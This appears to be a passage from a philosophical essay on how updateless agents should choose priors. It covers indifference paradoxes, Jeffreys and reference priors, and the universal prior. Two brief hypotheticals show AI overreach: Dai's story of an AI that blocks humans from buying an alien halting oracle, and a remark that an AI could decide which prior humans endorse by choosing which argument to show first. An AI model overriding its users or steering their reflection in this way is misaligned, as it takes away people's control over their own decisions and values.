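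The other objection is that the AI was right to make only rainbows. One reader argued that if humans don't care which world their values are satisfied in, the AI has no reason to find out which world this is and should make whatever takes fewer resources. The reader suspected that this seems wrong because people want to follow a good process for working out what they value, and aren't simply uncertain between two fixed sets of values. On this view, a properly built AI would follow that process too.

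Demski agreed that the AI should make rainbows if the even odds simply describe what we care about. But he said that if the odds express our uncertainty about our true values, we know that Geometric UDT is better by those values, whatever they are.

This holds only in comparison with the updateful policy. Always making rainbows is worth 200 if humans value rainbows, while Geometric UDT gets only 100. The bargain is a form of insurance that gives up 100 if humans value rainbows to save 90 if they value puppies. At even odds it loses 5 units on average, so an agent that trusts its odds should turn it down. In an earlier draft he posted with his reply, Demski himself came close to granting that the case for learning depends on our values not being nosy.

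The insurance makes more sense for an agent that doesn't trust its odds. Demski mentions that uncertainty without definite probabilities might justify his approach. He says this isn't the argument he was making, but it may be the better one. The AI's builders chose even odds because they had no idea which hypothesis was right, and an updateless AI that treats those odds as correct will act on them forever. If they had chosen 46 per cent for rainbows instead of 50, the AI would have made only puppies. It is reasonable to want some protection when the outcome depends so heavily on a guess.

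How much protection the bargain gives depends on the default, for which Demski offers two possibilities. The AI could maximize expected utility by its updated beliefs, or it could pick a hypothesis at random according to its updated probability and act on that. Both defaults give the same result once the AI knows what humans value. If it never finds out, under the first default it makes only rainbows and guarantees nothing to humans who value puppies, while the second gives each hypothesis an even chance of being acted on.

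### A standard for judging principles

Demski believes that everything he says about uncertain values also applies to uncertainty about the correct prior. If so, an agent that is unsure of its prior could treat the candidates as hypotheses and use the fair prior that results from the bargain. But it would need a reason to bargain in this way. Demski says he uses the Nash solution "mostly out of habit" and that other solutions are possible.

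The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, for instance, gives each party the same share of the most it could gain without anyone losing. In the example where both hypotheses gain 30 from the trade, their gains become about 31.1 and 28.7. The difference is small, but an agent that wants the correct prior has to choose between the two formulas, so it needs a principle for choosing and a reason to accept that principle.

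In *The AI-design regress*, Robinson (2025) describes a similar problem for AI designers. She argues that existing strategies for deciding where to stop are either too arbitrary or too hard to implement, and proposes her own.

A regress like this can sometimes converge on an answer even though it has no last step. Suppose one principle gives heads a probability of 1/1000 and another gives it 1/2. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.2505, and taking the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 0.031. The agent doesn't know which method is right, so it applies both to these two results and gets 0.141 and 0.093. Another round gives 0.117 and 0.115, and after one more, both are about 0.116. The agent can now justify paying Omega without knowing which method is correct.

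It reaches a single answer because both methods compromise. A method that doesn't compromise can end up determining the prior, even if the agent thinks that method is almost certainly wrong. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent confident in averaging and 1 per cent confident in always using the lowest figure. The first round gives 0.2505 by averaging and 0.001 by the other method. If the agent then averages these results, weighted by its confidence in each method, and repeats this at every level, the averaged figure drops a little each time. After about 330 more rounds it is below 1/101, so the agent refuses to pay Omega, and the figure keeps falling towards 0.001.

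Even when the regress settles, the answer depends on which methods the agent considered and how much weight it gave them. An agent that revises its prior based on newly discovered principles, as Macé and colleagues want, therefore needs some way to recognize that a principle is better.

### Whether reflection would converge

Philosophers often describe such reflection as a search for reflective equilibrium. A person starts with judgments about particular cases, looks for general principles that explain them, and adjusts both until they fit together. No principle has to come first, so this avoids the regress. But people who start with different judgments, or consider cases and principles in a different order, might end up with different principles.

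Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, tested this with computer simulations. Each simulated agent reasons about seven sentences linked by randomly generated arguments. It starts with commitments to accept some sentences and reject others, then alternately adjusts its theory and its commitments to raise a score. The score is weighted 55 per cent on how well the theory accounts for the commitments, 35 per cent on how much the theory explains with few sentences, and 10 per cent on how close the commitments are to the original ones. When several adjustments were equally good, Freivogel followed each one to see where it led.

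An agent reaches full equilibrium when its theory implies exactly the commitments it holds and no other combination of the two scores higher. Out of 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium. From 77 per cent of these, the agent could reach only one. From the rest, it could end up with different views depending on how it broke ties.

Agreement between agents was much rarer. Freivogel compared 2,444 pairs of agents that faced the same arguments from different starting points and could each reach only one full equilibrium. Only 27 per cent of the pairs reached the same one. But reflection did make their views more compatible, as the share of pairs that could combine their commitments without contradiction rose from 7 per cent to 31 per cent.

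In another set of simulations, Freivogel tried every possible starting point for each of 30 sets of arguments. Typically, about 870 starting points led to full equilibria, but only about 22 of these equilibria were different. Still, for every sentence, some equilibria included it and others included its negation. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify several incompatible positions, but not just any position. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a different model in which every agent is sure to reach an equilibrium. They too found it surprisingly hard to get a whole community to converge on a few equilibria.

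These models are far simpler than real reflection about priors. Freivogel's agents never talk to each other, and he thinks people who discovered they had reached very different conclusions would have a reason to keep reflecting. He also found that agents agree more when the score gives more weight to simple, wide-ranging theories. Agents choosing priors might converge for the same reason, if they all cared enough about simple principles. But they would also be reflecting on how much to care about simplicity.

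Suppose two agents accept the principle of indifference but also feel strongly that Omega's coin has a 1/1000 probability of landing heads. One gives up the 1/1000 figure, adopts 1/2 and pays. The other makes an exception to the principle and refuses to pay. Each now has a consistent view, and neither needs to have made a mistake in reasoning.

Reflection could identify a single correct prior only if agents reached the same prior whatever prior they started with and whatever order they considered the arguments in. They would also have to keep that prior after considering new arguments. Even then, they might agree only because they shared a bias. For example, people who evolved in similar surroundings may find the same principles obvious for reasons unrelated to whether those principles are correct.

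If the result of reflection depends on the order in which the agent considers the arguments, there could still be an objective prior, but the agent couldn't rely on reflection to find it. This is a problem for Demski's thought experiment, which assumes that the AI can discover which prior we endorse. Suppose we would endorse *P*₁ after hearing the arguments in one order and *P*₂ after hearing them in another. Then there is no single endorsed prior for the AI to discover, and if it chooses which argument to show us first, it determines which one we endorse.

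Bargaining would at least stop the AI from ignoring either candidate prior. If the default is to pick one at random, the AI pays Omega half the time. Paying more often is better by *P*₂ and worse by *P*₁, and paying less often is the reverse. No change is better by both, so the AI would keep the default and toss its own coin to decide whether to pay.

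## The square factory: whether ignorance fixes a unique prior

An agent that moves its prior for heads from 1/1000 to 1/2 because it can't tell the two outcomes apart is applying the principle of indifference. John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921, though he was critical of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, his version holds that if an agent knows of no reason to favour one of several alternatives, they are equally probable relative to what it knows. If the principle always worked, ignorance alone would fix an objective prior, and every agent could find it regardless of history or tastes.

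### One square, two probabilities

The principle works well when the alternatives form an obvious list. If a prize is behind one of three doors, each door gets probability 1/3. The principle becomes problematic when a quantity can vary continuously. The best-known example, from van Fraassen's *Indifference* (1989), is a factory that makes iron cubes, but squares are enough to show the problem.

Suppose a factory makes square plates with sides of up to 2 metres, and we want the probability that the next plate has a side of at most 1 metre. Indifference over side length gives 1/2, because such sides make up half the range. But a plate has a side of at most 1 metre exactly when its area is at most 1 square metre, and areas range up to 4 square metres, so indifference over area gives 1/4. For cubes, indifference over volume gives a third answer, 1/8.

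Someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer length to area, and can't accept both answers, because they give the same event different probabilities.

An updateless agent may act on the difference. Suppose Omega looks at the next plate. If the side is longer than 1 metre, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is at most 1 metre, Omega pays $200, but only to an agent that would have handed over the $100. If *p* is the prior probability of a small plate, a policy of paying is worth

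200*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 300*p* − 100,

which is positive when *p* is above 1/3. An agent that is indifferent over lengths values the policy at $50 and pays. One that is indifferent over areas values it at −$25 and refuses. Seeing the large plate doesn't make them agree, whereas updateful agents would both refuse.

Most commentators have called such problems ill posed because nobody has specified which variable the factory spreads evenly. Van Fraassen replies that this gives up the principle of indifference. The principle was meant to supply probabilities when information is missing, so it can't require that information first.

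### Using symmetry to choose the variable

The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to rescue the principle of indifference by applying it to whole problems instead of values. If two problems leave an agent with the same knowledge, it should assign the same probabilities in both. So the agent looks for changes that leave its problem essentially the same, and picks the prior that those changes don't affect.

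For the factory, one such change is measuring in feet instead of metres, which multiplies every length by a constant. The only kind of prior unaffected by this gives equal probability to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, so a side between 1 and 2 metres is as probable as one between 2 and 4. Its density is proportional to 1/*x*, and the weight of a range from *a* to *b* is log *b* − log *a*.

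This prior also gives the same probability for length and area. If sides run from 1 to 3 metres, the probability that a side is at most 2 metres is log 2/log 3, or about 0.63. The areas then run from 1 to 9 square metres, and the probability that an area is at most 4 square metres is log 4/log 9. The two probabilities are equal because squaring a number doubles its logarithm.

The original factory has no minimum plate size, however, so the method gives no probability. The range from zero to 1 metre contains infinitely many halvings, each with the same weight as the range from 1 to 2 metres. The agent has to choose a minimum size. If it is 10 centimetres, the probability of a side of at most 1 metre is 0.77, and if it is 1 millimetre, the probability is 0.91.

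Even with a minimum, the method fails on a problem from the mathematician Richard von Mises. A glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. How probable is it that at least half is water? The agent gets 1/2 if it applies the 1/*x* prior to the ratio of wine to water, but about 0.27 if it applies the same prior to water's share of the total. Jaynes acknowledged that he couldn't solve the problem, and suggested that it leaves so much unspecified that no prior could respect all its symmetries. Weisberg, in *Varieties of Bayesianism*, objects that the right probabilities can't depend on how someone poses the problem, and that the principle was supposed to cover exactly those cases where an agent has no further assumptions.

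Symmetry sometimes gives the right answer. In Buffon's needle problem, someone drops a needle on a floor with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. Spreading probability evenly over the needle's angle and its distance from the nearest line gives a 1/π chance, or about 0.32, that it crosses a line, and experiments agree closely. Spreading it evenly over a different pair of variables gives 1/4, but that spread doesn't stay even when the floor is turned, so symmetry rules it out. Van Fraassen attributes the success to a fact about the world, namely that nothing about the throw favours one direction.

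Jaynes also claimed to have solved Joseph Bertrand's puzzle from the 1880s, which asks how probable it is that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. Indifference over the chord's distance from the centre gives 1/2, over its endpoints 1/3, and over its midpoint 1/4. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) reads the principle of indifference as requiring only that rotating the circle makes no difference, and proves that every answer from 0 to 1 is then consistent with it. Jaynes got a single answer by requiring more symmetries. But *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) argues that his method can reproduce all the rival answers, because the same symmetries lead to different priors depending on how someone selects the chord.

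### Maximum entropy

Jaynes's other generalization, the principle of maximum entropy, applies when an agent has partial information. The entropy of a set of probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … is −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. The agent chooses the prior with the highest entropy among those that fit what it knows.

Suppose the factory makes plates with sides of 1, 2 or 3 metres. An agent that knows nothing else gives each size a probability of 1/3. If it also knows that the average side is 2.5 metres, it gives the three sizes probabilities of about 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62.

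Maximizing entropy gives a unique result, but the agent has to supply both the list of outcomes and the constraint. An infinite list requires a constraint, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no general theory of which constraint to use when. If the quantity is continuous, the result again depends on the choice of variable. For the original factory, maximizing entropy over lengths gives 1/2, and maximizing it over areas gives 1/4.

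Maximum entropy helps an updateless agent even less. The agent learned the average side length, so it can't use it to set its prior at time 0. Without constraints, maximum entropy over a finite list just gives every possibility equal probability, as the principle of indifference does.

### Jeffreys priors and reference priors

The statistician Harold Jeffreys found a rule that assigns the same probabilities whichever variable the agent uses. It starts from a model of how the data depend on the unknown quantity *θ*. The Fisher information *I*(*θ*) measures how sharply the probability of the data changes with *θ*, and the Jeffreys prior has a density proportional to √*I*(*θ*). If the agent switches from length to area, √*I*(*θ*) changes by exactly the factor needed to keep the probability of each range of plates the same.

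The answer now depends on the model instead of the choice of variable. If the agent will measure the plate with a ruler whose typical error is the same at every length, the Fisher information is constant over length, so the Jeffreys prior is uniform over length and gives a small plate probability 1/2. If the agent will instead weigh the plate on a scale with a constant typical error, the prior is uniform over weight, and so over area, and the probability is 1/4. An updateless agent would therefore pay Omega if it owned a ruler and refuse if it owned a scale, though neither instrument affects what the factory makes.

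José Bernardo's reference priors, introduced in 1979, extend the idea. *Reference priors for high energy physics* (2010) explains how to calculate how far an observation is expected to move an agent from a given prior. With unlimited observations the agent would learn the quantity exactly, and the total expected movement is the information it was missing at the start. The reference prior maximizes this missing information, so that the data have as much influence as possible. *The formal definition of reference priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) gives a general definition and a formula for one continuous unknown. In ordinary problems of that kind, the reference prior is the Jeffreys prior.

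A fixed model with one unknown quantity has a unique reference prior. If there are several unknowns, the reference prior depends on which quantity the statistician wants to estimate. For example, if plate sizes follow a bell curve with unknown mean and spread, the same reference prior works for estimating either one, but estimating their ratio requires a different prior. *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) calls this "disturbing" and says that ideally the prior would stay the same and only the losses would vary. *Rejoinder to Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) concedes that probably no single prior is optimal for everything.

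Jeffreys's rule gives one prior for all the quantities in a model, but Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, know of no case with several unknowns where they would recommend it. In one of their examples there are 1,000 categories and three observations, two in one category and one in another. The Jeffreys prior in effect adds half an observation to every category, so the two categories that contain all the data get a total probability of 0.8 per cent. Berger and colleagues would instead add about a thousandth of an observation to each category, which raises the total to 75 per cent.

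A statistician can use a separate prior for each question, but an updateless agent needs a single prior because it compares policies that cover all its choices at once.

Many reference priors also have infinite total weight, so they aren't strictly probabilities. Berger and colleagues justify them by showing when the conclusions drawn from data are close to those from an ordinary prior over a very wide range. But an updateless agent evaluates its policies before any data come in. If plates could be up to 1,000 metres wide, indifference over length would give a side of at most 1 metre a probability of 1 in 1,000. If they could be up to a million metres wide, the probability would be 1 in a million. Once a plate has been accurately measured, this difference hardly affects what an updateful agent believes about its size. But the updateless agent still evaluates policies using the original probability,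 which falls towards zero as the range grows.

### Ten kinds of normal predictor

The problem also arises with discrete types. In the game of Chicken, indifference between normal and crazy predictors gives the crazy type a probability of 1/2, well above the 1/10 at which Alice should swerve after a dare. But if she divides normal predictors into ten subtypes that all play the same way, there are eleven types, and indifference gives the crazy one a probability of 1/11. Daring is then worth about −0.91 and swerving −1, so she dares.

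Later evidence does not correct this choice, because she is updateless and keeps to her policy even when she learns from a dare that the predictor is crazy. If she updated on the dare, she would swerve whichever list she used.

Other agents can also influence her by adding to her list. If she starts with ten normal subtypes and one crazy type, a normal predictor can describe a second kind of crazy predictor to her. The crazy kinds then total 2/12 probability, so she swerves, and the normal predictor wins.

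To avoid this, she might count only the ways a predictor could respond to her two policies. There are four: it always dares, always swerves, dares only if she would give way, or dares only if she wouldn't. Each gets probability 1/4. This list doesn't grow when someone describes new subtypes, but it makes a predictor that seeks out crashes as likely as a normal one. Alice probably has good reason to think otherwise, but that reason comes from what she knows about how such agents arise.

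Indifference over a fine-grained list of possibilities can even stop an agent from learning. Weisberg considers ten tosses of a coin, which have 1,024 possible sequences. If each sequence is equally probable, the probability of a tenth head after nine heads is still 1/2. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap preferred to give equal probability to each possible number of heads, from none to ten, and then divide it equally among the sequences with that number. This makes the probability of a tenth head after nine heads 10/11. Carnap's choice seems better, but only to someone who already expects the future to resemble the past.

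Physics has a similar choice, and it took experiments to settle it because nobody could have worked out the answer from ignorance alone. Suppose two particles can each be in either of two states. If we count the particles separately, there are four arrangements, and the particles share a state with probability 1/2. If we count only how many are in each state, there are three arrangements, and the probability is 2/3. If no two particles may share a state, the probability is zero. Photons follow the second rule and electrons the third, while no known particles follow the first.

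A defender could reply that the principle applies only when the evidence favours no alternative over the others, and that Alice's evidence favours some of her eleven types over others. But the defender then has to define "favours no alternative" without assuming that the alternatives are equally probable. Weisberg thinks the principle may have no content left on this reading. The reply also doesn't help at time 0, when there is no evidence.

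### Objective and subjective Bayesians

Subjective Bayesians can argue from these difficulties that every coherent prior is permissible, but objective Bayesians can point to coherent priors that seem clearly irrational. In *Simplicity and indifference*, Schwarz imagines a murder that only the gardener, the butler or the cook could have committed. Someone who is confident, without further evidence, that the gardener did it seems to be making a mistake, and Schwarz asks which norm they violate if not a principle of indifference. Some coherent priors also make everything you have read about the 2008 American election strong evidence that McCain won.

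Subjective Bayesians can answer that a norm against these priors would have to specify how to divide up the possibilities. Only the gardener works outdoors, so indifference between indoor and outdoor staff gives him a probability of 1/2. Counting people rather than workplaces is natural, but the principle of indifference doesn't require it. Schwarz suggests giving equal probability to hypotheses that are equally simple and equally specific, but he admits that it is unclear what this implies for the factory.

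Williamson (2018) argues that an agent must follow indifference to minimize its worst-case expected loss. Suppose the loss is the squared distance between a forecast and the truth. For a coin, a forecast of 1/2 loses 0.25 however it lands, while a forecast of 0.4 for heads loses 0.36 if it lands heads. This is a good reason to choose the cautious forecast when the list of outcomes is fixed. But if the agent has to forecast which half of the range of lengths the plate falls in, the safest forecast gives each half 1/2, and if it has to forecast which quarter of the range of areas, the safest gives each quarter 1/4, so we are left with the two answers we started with.

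The best argument on the subjective side is that a prior represents what an agent believes and has nothing else to get right, and that shared evidence will lead reasonable people to agree. Lopez-Wild, in *Testing for Priors*, is sympathetic to this view but points out that people often have no precise beliefs to represent. A prior over every possible distribution on a line, which statisticians sometimes need, takes infinitely many numbers to specify. Shared evidence also doesn't reconcile updateless agents, so the agent that pays for the large plate and the agent that refuses will disagree forever, and on the subjective view neither has made a mistake.

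### Whether evidence permits more than one credence

A related dispute is over the uniqueness thesis, which holds that a body of evidence permits only one credence (degree of belief) in any proposition. Permissivists deny this. An objective Bayesian can be a permissivist if the requirements beyond coherence rule out some coherent priors but allow several. At time 0 an agent has no evidence, so the uniqueness thesis implies that there is exactly one rational prior.

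The strongest argument for uniqueness, which the philosopher Roger White developed, is that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. If the same evidence permitted both a high and a low credence, an agent that knew this would have no better reason for its credence than if it had picked one by tossing a coin. Permissivists can reply that the agent expects its own credence to be more accurate than the other. If its credence in heads is 1/2, it expects a squared error of 0.25 from that credence and about 0.5 from a credence of 1/1000, so it has a reason not to switch.

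This reply is convincing for an agent that already trusts its prior. It is less convincing for one asking what its prior should have been, because that agent no longer relies on the prior it would use to make the comparison. Schwarz, in *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors*, runs into this problem when he tries to say what makes a prior rational. He proposes that a rational prior leads to true beliefs both as things are and as they could easily have been. But what could easily have been the case depends on one's own prior, so the standard favours priors like those of whoever applies it. He reluctantly accepts this, and thinks that many priors are equally rational within limits.

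The strongest argument for permissivism is that careful people give different weights to considerations such as simplicity and fit with the data, and nobody has found a rule that shows only one weighting is right. All the repairs to indifference needed some input that ignorance doesn't supply. Defenders of uniqueness can reply that the rule may exist even though we haven't found it, just as a hard sum has one answer even when people disagree about it. This is fair, but we have a method for settling disagreements about sums. *Impermissive Bayesianism* finds the general considerations on both sides largely inconclusive. It also argues that White's defence of indifference and four of his arguments against permissivism fail.

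If there is one correct prior that nobody can identify, an updateless agent is hardly better off than if there were many.

### Building a prior from what would be surprising

Lopez-Wild proposes a method for agents that don't know which prior represents their beliefs. It asks them only what they would be surprised to see, and has three steps:

1. Specification: the agent writes a procedure that lists data sequences it would find abnormal, in stages that become stricter.
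2. Formalization: it finds every prior that gives the sequences at stage *n* a total probability of at most 1/2ⁿ.
3. Determination: it chooses one of these priors.

Lopez-Wild proves that at least one prior always passes the second step, and that a computer can calculate its probabilities. Usually many priors pass. An agent that can't choose among them can take a weighted average of a list of them. Each prior with a positive weight then gives probability 1 to the average's predictions merging with its own, so the choice matters little in the long run.

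An updateless agent may not be able to wait for the long run. Suppose it would be surprised if a coin began with a long streak of the same result. The first stage of the test for this contains every sequence that starts with two identical tosses, the second every sequence that starts with three, and so on. A prior that treats every toss as fair gives these stages probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so it passes. But a prior that gives heads a probability of 1/1000 on the first toss and treats all later tosses as fair also passes, because each later toss still has an even chance of matching the first.

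These two priors make identical predictions from the second toss onwards. But if Omega's $10,000 offer depends on the first toss, an updateless agent pays under one and refuses under the other. If it averages them with equal weights, it pays, but it refuses if the fair prior's weight is below about 1.8 per cent. Lopez-Wild acknowledges that the dispute between objective and subjective Bayesians arises again when the agent chooses the weights. The method is still useful because it excludes priors that conflict with the agent's expectations and requires much less of the agent than a complete prior.

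### Keeping a set of priors

Some critics of indifference think an ignorant agent should have imprecise probabilities, which Weisberg describes as a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Alice could then keep both 1/11 and 1/2 as priors for the crazy type rather than choose between them.

Daring is worth −0.91 under the first prior and −5 under the second, while swerving is worth −1 under both, so the set doesn't determine what she should do. This wouldn't be a problem for an updateful Alice, because every prior in the set gives the crazy type probability 1 after she sees a dare. But the updateless Alice still compares her policies using the original priors, which rank them differently no matter what she sees.

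She needs a further rule to decide. If she picks the policy with the best worst case, she swerves, since −1 is better than −5. If she allows any policy that is best by some prior in the set, she may dare or swerve. She could also minimize her maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a policy does than the best alternative under the same prior. Her maximum regret is 4 if she dares and 0.09 if she swerves, so she swerves under this rule too.

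The two cautious rules disagree about Omega's offer at the factory. Paying is worth $50 if the agent is indifferent over lengths and −$25 if it is indifferent over areas, while refusing is always worth nothing. An agent that judges each option by its worst case therefore refuses, but one that minimizes its maximum regret pays, because its regret could reach $50 if it refuses and only $25 if it pays.

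The agent must also decide which priors belong in the set. If Alice includes every probability from 0 to 1 to represent complete ignorance, her worst case for daring is a certain crash. She then swerves under either cautious rule, and every normal predictor can take advantage of her.

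## The universal prior and the alien with a halting oracle

The principle of indifference gives different priors for different lists of possibilities, and ignorance alone gives an agent no reason to choose one list over another. The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, specifies the list as every computer program that might have produced the agent's observations. It gives shorter programs more weight, which turns the old advice to prefer simple explanations into a formula.

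### How the prior works

Suppose an agent's observations form one long string of 0s and 1s. The definition starts from a universal machine, a computer that can imitate every other computer. It reads its program one bit at a time and can't erase what it has written. If a fair coin determines each bit of the program, a given program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight. The prior probability of a string *b* is the chance that the machine's output begins with *b*. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, writes it as

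λ(*b*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*ρ*)),

where the sum covers every program *ρ* that makes the machine write a string starting with *b*, leaving out programs that only add spare bits to a shorter one. If two programs did this, with lengths of 10 and 12 bits, *b* would get 2^(−10) + 2^(−12), or about 0.0012. To predict the next bit after *b*, the agent divides the prior of "*b* followed by 1" by the prior of *b*. (Some programs stop writing, so the probabilities can add up to less than one. Rescaling fixes this, though there is more than one way to rescale.)

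Suppose the agent has seen ten 0s. The program "keep writing 0" might take 20 bits, and "write ten 0s, then keep writing 1" might take 30. The first program then has 1,024 times the weight of the second, so the agent expects another 0. But Neth points out that the lengths are reversed on some "gruesome" machines, and an agent that uses one of those expects a 1.

The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. If machine *U* can run an interpreter for machine *V* that is *c* bits long, then any program for *V* also runs on *U* at a cost of *c* extra bits. The length of the shortest program for a string is called its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, so for every string *x*

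*K*ᵤ(*x*) ≤ *K*ᵥ(*x*) + *c*.

The constant *c* depends on the two machines but not on *x*. The prior based on *U* therefore gives every string at least 2^(−*c*) times what the prior based on *V* gives it, and the same holds with *U* and *V* swapped, though the constant may differ.

The prior is called universal because it gives every computable hypothesis some weight, whichever machine the agent uses. If a deterministic program produces the data, the number of wrong predictions is at most proportional to the length of the shortest such program, and changing the machine changes this bound only by a constant. Priors based on different machines also assign probability zero to the same events, so by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem their predictions almost surely merge. Supporters conclude that the prior is also objective, since the choice of machine makes no difference in the long run.

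### How seven bits can reverse a choice

For an updateless agent, the choice of machine can matter forever. Suppose A and B are the two candidates for a law of nature, and Omega makes its usual offer with A in place of heads and B in place of tails.

If we consider only these two laws and the shortest program for each, the agent's choice depends on the machine. On one machine, the two programs are equally long, so each law gets a prior of 1/2 and the agent pays, as it would with a fair coin. On another, the program for B is seven bits shorter than the program for A, so B gets 128 times the weight and A's prior is 1/129. Paying then has an expected value of about −$22, so the agent refuses. If B's program were only six bits shorter, A's prior would be 1/65 and the agent would still pay.

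Seven bits is the length of one character in ASCII, the standard code for plain text. Interpreters that translate one ordinary programming language into another are thousands of bits long, so the invariance theorem easily allows a seven-bit difference.

An updateful agent recovers quickly from a bad choice of machine. If its prior favors B over A by a factor of 128, seven observations that are each twice as likely under A as under B bring the odds back to even. An updateless agent keeps paying or refusing according to the machine it started with, however many experiments it runs.

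*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, a 2015 LessWrong post, combines the universal prior with updateless decision theory and accepts that only expectations from the prior matter. Its author thought that differences between machines would become negligible for agents with a lot of evidence. A reader replied that the factor by which they differ still matters when it multiplies utilities, because evidence can't correct utilities the way it corrects predictions. The mugging supports the reader's point. The author also suggested in the discussion that changing the machine amounts to changing the utility function, but that gives up the claim that the prior is objective.

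Updateful agents aren't completely safe either, because the invariance theorem is about prediction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no similar theorem can hold for the choices of AIXI, an idealized agent that starts with a universal prior over all computable environments, updates on what it sees, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

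Their clearest example is what they call a dogmatic prior:

1. Choose any computable policy, however bad.
2. Add a hypothetical environment that looks normal as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives it no reward ever again if it deviates.
3. Give the threatening environment ten times the weight of the normal ones, which still makes a universal prior.

Rewards in each environment lie between 0 and 1. Deviating from the policy yields nothing in the threatening environment and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. The agent therefore follows the policy whenever it expects the policy to yield more than 0.1. As long as it does, both kinds of environment produce the same observations, so it never learns that the threat is empty.

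AIXI could escape by sometimes exploring at random, as Leike and Hutter mention. But exploration can't help an updateless agent choose between paying and refusing in the case of the two laws, because the agent already knows which law holds.

### Looking for a natural machine

A natural response is to rule out strange machines. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, imagines a friend who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. This belief is reasonable relative to some universal machine whose programming language has a short command for a world with Bigfoot next door. Matolcsi can tell his friend that they would agree after unlimited evidence, but he wants a better answer because he has to decide now whether to go in.

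Choosing among reasonable machines is much harder than seeing that something is wrong with the Bigfoot machine. One reader of Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012) asked how many bits it takes to specify Maxwell's equations, since they describe continuous fields and Turing machines work in discrete steps. A machine that handled continuous quantities directly would favour different theories, and neither machine is obviously rigged. Picking the simplest machine doesn't solve the problem, because which machine is simplest depends on the language used to describe them.

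The same reader suggested rating the machines against each other, so that a machine counts as natural if the others can imitate it with short programs. Another reader compared this to finding the long-run distribution of a random walk among machines, and warned that some random walks have none. The physicist Markus Müller had already studied this approach in 2010 and proved that no such distribution exists over all universal machines. Leike and Hutter, who cite his attempt, see no sign of an answer.

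### Convergence or computability

The universal prior is also uncomputable. To find the shortest program that writes a string, an agent would have to know that no shorter program will ever write it, but it can't always tell whether a program that is still running will run forever. Supporters reply that an agent can approximate the prior, for example by stopping the search after a fixed time and using the shortest program found by then.

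Neth argues that this reply conflicts with the appeal to convergence. His argument uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable prior *P*, a program can write an infinite string one bit at a time, always choosing the bit to which *P* gives a lower probability. *P* never gives the chosen bit a probability above 1/2, so its probability for the whole string shrinks to zero. Every computable prior therefore rules out at least one computable string.

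Another approximation, *Q*, may rule out a different string and give the string that *P* rules out a probability of 1/1000. If the data follow the string that *P* rules out, *Q* becomes almost certain of each new bit, while *P* never does better than a coin toss. The two never agree, though they see the same data and both approximate a universal prior. Drawing on Nielsen and Stewart's work, Neth adds that if *Q* gives positive probability to an event that *P* rules out, *Q* must also give positive probability to their disagreement growing towards its maximum.

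Neth poses a dilemma for supporters of the universal prior. If they rely on convergence, they need a prior that nobody can compute. If they rely on approximations, they lose the guarantee of convergence, and the choice of machine may matter forever even for an updateful agent. They could insist that all acceptable approximations rule out the same strings, but that would be a substantive assumption about the world, which the universal prior was meant to avoid.

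They might also say that the agent's real prior is the uncomputable one and that its approximations are only tools for reporting it. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if an agent could have such a prior. He doubts that it can, because any physical agent seems able to represent and act on only a computable prior.

An updateless agent doesn't benefit from convergence, so the approximation only adds another arbitrary choice, which is how long to search. Suppose the shortest programs for laws A and B are equally long, but the one for A runs very slowly, and the shortest fast program for A is seven bits longer. An agent that stops its search early gives A a prior of 1/129 and refuses to pay Omega, while one that searches for longer gives A a prior of 1/2 and pays.

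### The aliens' black box

Even with an agreed machine and unlimited computing time, the universal prior covers only computable worlds. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, illustrates this limit with a story about the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If one could, someone could write a program that used it to predict its own behaviour and then did the opposite.

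In the story, an advanced alien civilization contacts Earth and says that some laws of physics are uncomputable. The aliens claim to make halting oracles, black boxes that solve the halting problem, answering one query an hour. They hand over a free sample and offer to sell more at a reasonable price, but nobody may look inside. Scientists test the box in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. Many people are ready to buy, but an AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud won't allow it. The AI uses the universal prior, so it gives halting oracles a probability of zero and attributes every correct answer to chance.

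Conditionalization can't raise a probability of zero. But a person might start with odds of 1 to 1,000 for a real oracle against a computable fake. If the aliens' claim and the test results are 10,000 times more likely if the oracle is real than if it is fake, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of a real oracle.

It is less clear whether anyone could get such strong evidence. Later that week, Hal Finney (2005) asked in *Re: is induction unformalizable?* how well people could test the box. He also raised the possibility of an efficient algorithm for all problems whose solutions are easy to check. Aliens with such an algorithm could answer many hard questions without an oracle.

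*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* develops this doubt in a discussion with Dai. People can check the box's answers only for programs whose behaviour they can prove, so a simpler explanation than an oracle is that the box searches for proofs in standard set theory. Dai replied that the box might always answer within a fixed time, and give plausible answers even to questions that standard set theory can't settle. The reply to Dai was to suspect a stronger theory instead, perhaps one that humans can't formulate. Dai thought that enough tests would rule out every simple theory.

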